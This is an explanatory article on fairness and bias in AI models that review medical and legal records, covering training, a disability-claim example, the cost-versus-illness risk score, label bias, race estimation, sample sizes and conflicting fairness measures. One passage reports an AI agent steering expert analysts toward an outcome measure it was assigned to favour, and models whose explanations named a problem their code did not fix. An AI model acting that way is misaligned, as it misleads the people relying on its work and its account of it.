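# Fairness and Bias in Language and Vision Models That Review Medical and Legal Documents

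## How models review medical and legal records

Hospitals, insurers, courts and government agencies hold enormous numbers of records about people, including clinic notes, X-rays, benefit claims, police reports and immigration files, and they increasingly use AI models to read them. Document review means reading these records to label, extract, summarise, rank or recommend, whether a person or a model does it. Fairness researchers study whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others without a good reason, and how this affects them.

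Most of these models are pretrained. A developer trains them on a large general collection of text or images, and someone then adapts or prompts them for a particular job. Users seldom build a model from scratch. About half of the US hospitals that use AI said in a 2025 survey that they had developed some of their tools themselves, but Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, think these tools are mostly commercial models that the hospitals modified, for instance with new instructions. A hospital that wrote its own instructions can still know very little about how the underlying model was trained.

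### How developers build the models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. Few developers publish the text they used, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of its models. The researchers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with web pages as the largest source. They then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and added a stage to extend the length of document the model can take in. Finally, they tuned the model on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers,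 and by reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards outputs that pass a check.

Developers choose a model's training text well before it reviews any records. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the English documents from their collection of PDFs. They also removed documents that tied medical or other personal details to an individual, unless the document was of a kind meant for the public. That protects privacy, but it probably also means that a model learns about patients mainly from what other people have published about them. The team used a quality score to select web pages. In one of their examples, the procedure discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. Outsiders can check whose writing a filter like this removes only if the model is open.

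An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, which turns those numbers into a score for a condition such as a collapsed lung. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) describes this arrangement for chest X-rays, with a pretrained encoder and one added layer that ends in a single output. The encoder can learn from images alone, as RAD-DINO does, or from X-rays paired with their written reports, as CheXzero does; *From Adults to Children* (2026) surveys both approaches. Training on pairs makes the numbers for an X-ray more similar to those for its own report and less similar to those for other reports. The way radiologists describe X-rays therefore shapes the encoder, even if it is never trained on diagnosis labels.

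A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text or labels. One well-documented example is Google's MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) from Google Research and Google DeepMind, the developers further trained an existing general image encoder on more than 33 million medical images with text. About 32.6 million of those were patches of tissue slides, so X-rays, scans, skin photographs and eye images made up about 2% of the medical pairs. The developers then continued the language model's pretraining so that it could use the new encoder's output. Finally, they trained the model to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions and used reinforcement learning on medical images with text.

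A user can adapt any of these models by training it further on local examples (fine-tuning) or simply by writing a prompt, the instructions given to the model along with the record.

### Five jobs

Labelling puts a record, or a page of one, into a category. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 45% of US hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart. On the legal side, the US immigration agency has an "evidence classifier" that tags unlabelled pages in an application, according to a report on the agency's inventory by FedScoop, a government technology news site.

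Extraction pulls particular facts out of a long file. Google's developers fine-tuned MedGemma to retrieve information from electronic health records, which halved its errors. According to a description published by ACT-IAC, a government technology council, the US Social Security Administration's IMAGEN tool turns the clinical text in disability files into data so that adjudicators can find the relevant evidence more easily.

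A third of hospitals use AI to summarise a patient's chart when one nurse hands over to another. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that federal judges are exploring generative tools for drafting procedural histories, the part of a ruling that recounts the case so far. British asylum officials have tried a tool that summarises interviews.

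Models can help rank patients and investigations by priority. About 59% of hospitals use predictive models to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. The immigration inventory that FedScoop examined lists a fraud-detection system that may use machine learning to help prioritize investigations.

Some models recommend the decision itself. AI tools recommend treatments at 41% of hospitals. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) plans a tool named Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would propose a disability rating for a claims processor to approve. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military and veterans, found the tool in the department's inventory.

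These jobs overlap. Even labeling pages, which seems clerical, can determine which page an officer opens first. In Mondaq's *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*, lawyers warn applicants that documents that don't fit the classifier's expected categories may get less attention. This is a reasonable guess by practitioners, but they did not measure the effect.

### One record, from the page to a decision

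Suppose a 54-year-old hotel cleaner with back pain and a numb leg applies for US disability benefits. Slides from the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026) workshop describe how such claims are reviewed. A state office collects her medical records and works through up to five questions: whether she earns more than the limit ($1,690 a month in 2026), whether she has a severe impairment that has lasted or will last a year, whether it matches one on an official list, whether she can do her old work, and whether she can do any other work. Her own account of her symptoms cannot establish the impairment. The office needs clinical signs or laboratory findings from an approved kind of clinician.

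Suppose the office gives her 600 pages to a language model, which extracts the findings and writes a summary for the examiner. A difference between groups can arise at five points in this process.

The earliest source of bias is the *pretraining text*. If that text often connects women in low-paid work with vague or exaggerated pain, the model may lean toward the same interpretation wherever such a woman's file is ambiguous. The staff at the state office did not choose this association and cannot see it.

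*The record's own wording* can also introduce bias. One doctor writes "patient claims her leg goes numb" and another writes "leg numbness on walking". If doctors use "claims" more often for some groups, even a faithful summary will repeat that doubt. The record may also be thin, because the office requests evidence from the sources a claimant names, and a woman who could never afford a specialist has none to name. Her doctor may also have had software draft the note, since 73% of US hospitals now use tools that draft clinical notes from a recording of the visit. Social Security sponsored the National Academies workshop partly to learn how AI is affecting the records it receives.

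To evaluate the summary, the office needs *reference answers*, which it will treat as correct. If it uses past examiners' decisions, any differences in how those examiners treated different groups become part of the standard. Labelers can also have habits that are easy to miss. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) describe junior lawyers who review batches with almost no relevant documents and mark some relevant anyway, because finding none feels like failing at the job. In medical imaging, labels can differ because labelers have different information. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) points out that labels drawn from radiology reports reflect the patient's clinical context, while experts who label the image alone typically have no patient history, so the same output can be correct under one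 reasonable set of labels and wrong under another.

The prompt also affects the summary. "List the findings that limit standing" and "list the inconsistencies in the claimant's account" will produce very different summaries of the same file. An office might use the second prompt only for certain types of claim, which certain groups happen to file. The prompt may also include or omit the claimant's name, sex and first language. Even a line with no medical content can change results. Google's developers found that telling general-purpose models to act as a helpful medical or radiology assistant could raise their scores.

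The *reader of the output* comes last. An examiner with a backlog may not check the summary against the file. If examiners check mainly when a summary surprises them, and different things surprise them about different groups of people, they will catch the model's errors more often for some groups than for others.

### What "bias" means

Lawyers, statisticians and engineers use the word "bias" differently, and they can misunderstand each other without noticing at first. For a lawyer, bias usually suggests discrimination. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where someone intentionally disadvantages a protected group, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice has a discriminatory effect. A statistician means an error that leans consistently in one direction, such as the error that results when a tool learns from one region's cases and is then used on another's. An engineer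 may mean a number that a neural network uses alongside its weights, which is unrelated to how the network treats people. Emory and Grossman add a benign sense, a tendency the designer intends. For example, software for finding relevant documents in a lawsuit ought to lean towards relevant documents.

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in a model's output or errors that the task does not justify. This is close to the international standards body's definition, cited by Emory and Grossman, of a "systematic difference in treatment", but it adds the requirement that the difference be unjustified. A model that flags prostate cancer only in men is not biased in this sense, because the task justifies the difference. The difference must also be systematic. If the cleaner's summary changes whenever her name is changed, but in no consistent direction, the model is inconsistent,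 which is a separate fault.

Emory and Grossman also claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. This seems to hold only when evaluators compare a model's outputs with the truth. If they use an office's past decisions as the correct answers instead, the model could reproduce the office's past discrimination perfectly and show no statistical error.

Bias can do two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a person is denied something or gets less of it, such as care, liberty, asylum or, for the cleaner, a monthly payment. Representational harm occurs when a model portrays a person or group in a demeaning, stereotyped or incomplete way. A summary that calls the cleaner "non-compliant" and omits that she had no transport to the clinic does this kind of harm, whatever happens to her claim. The two harms often occur together, because the next person to read the summary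 may act on it. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) found that bias and fairness were the most common concern in the 27 studies it reviewed. It describes this concern as "disadvantages or misrepresentations", which roughly matches the two kinds of harm.

### Counting errors

In this invented example, a tool is designed to flag files that contain evidence of a qualifying impairment, and experts then read 1,000 files to determine which ones do.

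| | Evidence present | Evidence absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the file | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Tool does not flag it | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of files that contain the evidence, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity and document reviewers call recall, is the share of those 200 files that the tool flags. It flags 160, or 80%, and misses the evidence of the other 40 claimants. The tool also flags 80 of the 800 files that lack the evidence, which is a false positive rate of 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged files that contain the evidence, here 160 of 240, or about 67%.

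Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 files in another group of 1,000 contain the evidence, and the true and false positive rates stay the same, the tool flags 40 files correctly and 95 wrongly, and its positive predictive value drops to about 30%. Most flags for this group are then wrong, although the tool detects evidence equally well in both groups. Formal measures of fairness largely compare such rates between groups, and as this example suggests, they will not all agree.

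### Where the tools are in use

Hospitals have adopted AI fastest. Using answers from 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the whole country, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. AI helped interpret medical images in 55% of hospitals, write discharge summaries in 34% and generate requests for an insurer's prior authorisation in 30%. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI. The survey doesn't measure how much each hospital uses AI, so a hospital testing it on one ward may count the same as one running it on every chart.

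There is less evidence about the courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 15.5% used one to review documents. These figures are rough because judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply.

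US federal agencies must list their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about double the 1,757 in 2024. Social Security's list has for some time included Insight, which analyses the text of disability decisions and warns adjudicators of possible quality problems (Social Security Administration, 2024). The agency also has federal modernisation money to improve IMAGEN, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

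The VA reported 367 uses of AI, 28 of them for processing benefits. Most of the 28 were not yet in operation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Two that are in operation retrieve evidence for a claim and pre-fill parts of a memo on toxic exposure. Inventories can be out of date, or at least differ from practice. The War Horse reported that a congressman said the VA had been piloting a tool since August 2025 that fills in disability questionnaires from medical records, while the department's website still listed a similar program as not yet deployed. Thomas, chief scientist of the US government's audit office, testified to Congress in July 2026 that the VA was exploring AI for the intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of claims (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2026). Thomas also warned that errors could be hard to detect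 because generative models are opaque.

How closely anyone monitors these tools depends partly on whether the government classifies their use as "high-impact", which means the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security put 35 of its law enforcement uses in this category. The VA's spokesman says its memo tool "does not make any decisions about the claims", which may well be accurate. By the same reasoning, a tool that only retrieves evidence could fall outside the definition, even though an examiner is unlikely to consider a page that the tool missed.

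## Choosing the decision, the reference answers and the groups to test

Before running any test, an auditor has to settle which decision the output affects, which answers count as correct, and which groups of people to compare. Any of these choices can change the result. The same scores from one hospital algorithm looked fair to Black patients when researchers checked them against medical costs, but badly biased when they checked them against illness.

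### The decision and who bears its errors

If a tool that flags disability files misses evidence of an impairment, the claimant may lose a monthly payment, whereas a wrong flag mostly wastes some of an examiner's time. The auditor should therefore above all compare this tool's true positive rates between groups. False positive rates matter more to claimants when a tool flags benefit claims for possible fraud, because a wrong flag can put an honest claimant through an investigation, while a missed fraud costs the public money.

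Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises writing down what an ideal algorithm would tell the decision-maker before working with any data. For a disability examiner, that might be "every clinical finding that limits how long this person can stand". An auditor can check a summary against that much more easily than against a goal like "a good summary of the file".

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) designed an audit around one decision, whether to prescribe opioids. They trained nine language models and set out to measure whether each would over-prescribe or under-prescribe to patients of different ethnicities, genders and ages. Either error harms the patient, through untreated pain or a risk of addiction. The team also ran a general bias test, in which the models continued Wikipedia sentences about people and software rated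 the tone. The models trained on medical text showed no significant shift in tone for either gender, but a hospital could learn very little from that result about how they would prescribe.

Insurers also use AI to review requests for coverage, and a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making*, many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

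### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used commercial tools, a conventional risk score that used insurance claims and did not read clinical notes.

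The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of each patient's claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

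Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

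The bias came from the reference answer. No dataset records future health needs, so the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's total medical spending. It predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. By predicting cost accurately, the algorithm therefore ranked Black patients too low for help, even though it never used their race.

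Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. These results are probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no hospital knows in advance. The illness model's highest-risk patients accounted for less of the total spending than the cost model's (12.1% against 16.5%) but more of the chronic illness (14.8% against 10.5%).

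The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

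Even the better target, the count of chronic conditions, misses those that no clinician has diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the study understates the gap.

Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. He also told TIME that the problems are fixable and that work with some of the companies removed much of the bias. In June 2026, on the KFF podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased* (2026), he discussed the industry's progress since the study. It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost.

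A language model could easily have the same fault. If a hospital fine-tunes one on clinic notes to predict which patients will be expensive next year, then treats its output as a measure of need, an audit that compares the predictions with actual spending may find nothing wrong.

### Past decisions as correct answers

Offices that review documents usually have many past decisions they could use as reference answers, but a model trained on those decisions can learn any bias in them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how St George's, a medical school, trained an admissions algorithm on its earlier choices, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Obermeyer warns that if insurance reviewers denied underserved patients' claims for unjust reasons, a model that learns from those denials will keep denying such claims.

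Past charging decisions are also risky reference answers. Suppose a prosecutor's office gives a model old police reports and counts it correct when it recommends the charge the office brought. If prosecutors charged Black suspects more severely for the same conduct, a model that treats suspects alike scores lower for doing so. The reports may also be skewed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people.

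Sometimes the label covers more than the behavior it is meant to identify. The UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, which requires knowing what a claimant intended. According to Coston, it used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label, so honest mistakes counted as fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some disability and age groups than for others. One plausible reason is that people who struggle with the forms make more honest mistakes, though the label is unlikely to explain all of the differences.

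Missed diagnoses cause the opposite problem. If a doctor overlooked a disease, the chart records a healthy patient, and a model that correctly finds the disease is marked as giving a false positive. Chest X-ray models that underdiagnose some groups may have learned to do so partly from labels like these. Specialists could check how often diagnoses were missed in each group by re-reading a sample of records without seeing the original conclusions, at least where the records contain enough evidence.

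In other cases, the correct answer is known only for some people. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge grants release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if anyone observed it and 0 if not. Y is therefore 0 whenever the outcome was not observed, and an analyst can misread that zero as "nothing bad happened".

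A past decision can also change the outcome that the record shows. Patients in a care programme may stay well because of the programme, so a model trained on their records learns that people like them are low-risk and don't need it. What the hospital wants to know is how they would have fared without the extra care. One remedy is to train only on patients who did not get it:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

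Here X is what the record contains, T = 0 means the patient was not in the programme, and Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have had without it. The two sides are equal only if X captures everything that affected both selection and health, and if some patients of every kind stayed out of the programme.

Analysts who leave this choice to a language model should check its work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code for risk predictors in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, the first six models tested never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt gave the target,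 the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. Experts may not catch a poor choice either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

Coston proposes a statistical test of what a model has learned to predict. The analyst names an acceptable outcome, such as later grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. After recalibrating the model's scores separately for each outcome, the analyst tests whether they predict the acceptable one with clearly less error. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because there may be too little data. Passing can mislead if the acceptable outcome is a poor choice. The care-management algorithm might well have passed with cost as the acceptable outcome and race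 as the impermissible one. A more revealing test would have made illness the acceptable outcome and cost the impermissible one.

### Choosing the groups

Auditors tend to start with the groups that the records identify, usually by race, sex and age. Runquist (2026) finds in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that the evidence in health care is deepest on anti-Black bias and has gaps for other groups. A lack of published findings about a group is therefore weak evidence that models treat it fairly.

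Race fields can be blank or wrong, for example because a clerk guessed instead of asking or the patient arrived unconscious. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' own reports from the hospital's records. They put anyone who identified as Black in the Black group, set aside those who reported another race or ethnicity, and treated all remaining patients as White. If an auditor applies such a rule to files with blank race fields, those patients are counted as White. Reporting these patients separately is safer, since a model may also be least accurate for people with incomplete records.

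The language field in a patient's record may also be wrong, because the clinic's software fills in "English" by default or because the patient brings a daughter to interpret and never asks the clinic for an interpreter. An auditor can contact a sample of patients to measure how often the field is right, or search the notes for mentions of an interpreter.

When race is missing, US analysts often estimate it from name and address. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census data on the racial make-up of people with the person's surname. It then multiplies each group's share by the fraction of that group's national population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White, and the neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 White Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.6,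 so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%.

The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. It can fail for a woman who took her husband's surname, someone with mixed ancestry, or a Black family in a mostly White suburb. If a person has no stable address, the analyst has only the name.

These errors can make the measured gap between groups smaller or larger than the real one. Suppose a tool finds the evidence in 90% of White claimants' files and 80% of Black claimants' files. If a fifth of the files that the analyst labels Black belong to White claimants, and a tenth of those labelled White belong to Black claimants, the measured rates are 89% for White claimants and 82% for Black claimants, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. If the method mainly recognises Black claimants in segregated, poor neighbourhoods,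 and those claimants' medical records are thinner, the measured gap may be larger than the real one. Using the probabilities as weights, instead of giving each person one label, makes use of uncertain cases but does not remove these problems. The estimates are worth comparing with self-reported race wherever both exist.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a gap. If a tool finds the evidence for 90% of Black men and White women but only 80% of Black women and White men, and the four groups are the same size, the rate is 85% for Black people, White people, men and women alike. The gap appears only when results are compared across intersectional groups, which are defined here by race and sex together. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the way they assigned race kept them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

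Audits often leave out disability, insurance status, housing and language, although these can affect both what a record contains and how a model reads it. The care-management study could not include uninsured patients, because the hospital's sample included only people with commercial insurance or Medicare. Obermeyer testified that poorer, rural and less-educated patients face the same kind of bias wherever they get less care than they need. Homelessness may appear only in a social worker's note, so identifying homeless patients can itself require document review, which has its own errors. An auditor who cannot test every group should start with those for whom the decision matters most and there is a specific reason to expect worse records or less accurate reading by the model.

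### How many documents the test needs

A small sample can easily miss a serious gap. To compare two groups' true positive rates, p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about this many truly positive documents from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 90% and 85%:

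n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

Only truly positive documents count towards this number. If 5% of documents are truly positive, the auditor must randomly draw about 680 ÷ 0.05 = 13,600 documents per group to find enough. Detecting a smaller gap requires many more documents.

| True positive rates | Positive documents per group | All documents per group, base rate 5% | All documents per group, base rate 20% |
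|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 90% and 87.5% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

A short pilot, such as the one British asylum officials ran, is unlikely to reach these numbers for each nationality. Adding documents from the larger group can't fully make up for a shortage in the smaller one. If the smaller group has the 85% rate, the auditor needs at least 400 positive documents from it, however many the larger group supplies.

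Testing many groups raises the required number further. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by ten brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the required number from 680 to about 1,160.

Experts' time is expensive, so an auditor can have them read all the files the tool flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sample to represent every unflagged file. Reading only the flagged files would leave out every positive document the tool missed and make the true positive rate look perfect. The combined method finds positives faster than a random sample of all files, although a few missed documents with large weights can make the estimate unstable.

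Some groups will still be too small to measure precisely. With 100 positive documents and a measured rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The auditor should publish that range. The auditor can also enlarge a group by combining files from several offices or years, if the tool and the way people write the records are much the same across them.

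## Choosing a measure of fairness

An auditor with reference answers and enough documents from each group can compare the groups in several ways, and a tool can pass one comparison but fail another. Some of these measures conflict mathematically, so the auditor has to decide which matter most for the decision at hand.

### Six measures and one example

Suppose a tool flags documents that contain a certain kind of evidence, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 documents from each of two groups. The evidence appears in 40% of group A's documents and 20% of group B's. In both groups, the tool finds 80% of the documents with the evidence and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

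| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 80 |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 67% |

In the formulas below, G is the group, Y = 1 means the evidence is present, and F = 1 means the tool flags the document. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the tool flags a document from group A.

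*Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

Equal selection rates protect a group's share of whatever a flag brings, such as a job interview. Measuring them requires no reference answers, which is one reason many legal and professional frameworks use them, according to Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. In US employment law, the four-fifths rule counts a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers now use the rule widely. The example tool fails it, since group B's rate is only 63% of group A's. But a perfect tool would flag 40% of group A's documents and 20% of group B's, a ratio of only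 50%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that equal rates allow careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. If the tool flagged 380 of group B's documents at random, the selection rates would match, but it would find only about 76 of the 200 with evidence.

*Equal true positive rates*, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, compare only the documents that contain the evidence:

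P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. This is the same as requiring equal false negative rates, because the two rates add up to 100% within each group. The measure protects people who qualify for a benefit that a flag brings, but it does not compare error rates among people who should not be flagged. A fraud detector could therefore wrongly flag 10% of honest claimants in one group and 50% in another and still meet the requirement.

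A developer can also equalise the rates by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and illustrates it with an imaginary lung cancer tool that misses more cases among Black patients. The developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, until further false alarms would be unacceptable. They then close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This makes the tool miss more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

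*Equal true and false positive rates together*, or equalized odds, require:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

This also protects people who should not be flagged. The example tool passes, but one in three of its flags is wrong in group B, compared with about one in six in group A. If every flag starts an investigation, a larger share of group B's investigations will be groundless. A tool that flags half of all documents at random is useless, but it also passes, because its true and false positive rates are both 50% in every group.

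*Equal positive predictive value*, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

Requiring equal predictive value across groups protects people from a reader who trusts all flags equally when one group's flags are less reliable. The example tool doesn't meet this requirement, because 84% of its flags are right for group A and only 67% for group B. But predictive value doesn't measure how much evidence a tool misses. If the tool flagged only 19 of group B's documents and 16 of those flags were right, its predictive value would be 84% in both groups, but it would miss 184 of group B's 200 documents with evidence.

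*Calibration within groups* applies to tools that give a probability score, S, instead of a flag:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

If a tool's scores are calibrated within each group, 70% of the documents that score 0.7 in each group contain the relevant evidence. A reader can then interpret a score without knowing the person's group. To check calibration, an auditor sorts each group's scores into bands and compares the average score in each band with the share of documents that contain the evidence. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) reports the error in the worst band as well as the average error, because an average can hide one band where the scores are badly wrong. A test of how well the tool ranks documents cannot replace this check, because halving every score in one group leaves the ranking within that group unchanged. This helps explain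 why *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) tests both ranking and calibration.

Calibrated scores can still be very unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. In the running example, a tool could give every group B document a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for group B, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the tool would never flag a group B document.

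*Worst-group performance* drops the requirement of equality. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model h whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise over h: max over groups k of error(h, k)

Minimising the highest group error rate gives developers no reason to level down, that is, to make results worse for one group just to match another. If some model has the same error rate in every group, the best model under this rule has no group with a higher rate than that, so no group is worse off. But which group counts as worst off depends on the error measured. In the example, group A has more wrong results (140 against 120), while group B has the lower predictive value. The rule also fails if it uses the false negative rate alone, because a tool that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero. Diana and colleagues therefore set a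 maximum for each group's rate and minimise the overall error within that limit. Such a limit can leave a wide gap between groups. If every group's true positive rate must be at least 80%, a tool with rates of 99% and 81% passes.

### Why the measures conflict

If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

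If the base rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, a tool with a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% in both groups flags 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of group A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of group B. When base rates differ, a tool with the same TPR and FPR in both groups must have unequal selection rates, unless its TPR equals its FPR, in which case a flag carries no information.

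Positive predictive value (PPV) conflicts with the error rates in a similar way. In a group of N documents, the tool makes TPR × p × N correct flags and FPR × (1 − p) × N wrong ones. PPV is the correct share of all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. This gives:

FPR × (1 − p) × N = TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N produces the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the conflict:

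FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

A group's false positive rate depends on its base rate, positive predictive value and true positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct flags.

In the example, suppose a developer wants to raise group B's predictive value to group A's 84% while keeping group B's true positive rate at 80%. The tool could then make only 30 wrong flags in group B, a false positive rate of 3.75%, compared with 10% in group A. The developer could instead add 100 wrong flags in group A, which would lower that group's predictive value to 67% without helping anyone in group B.

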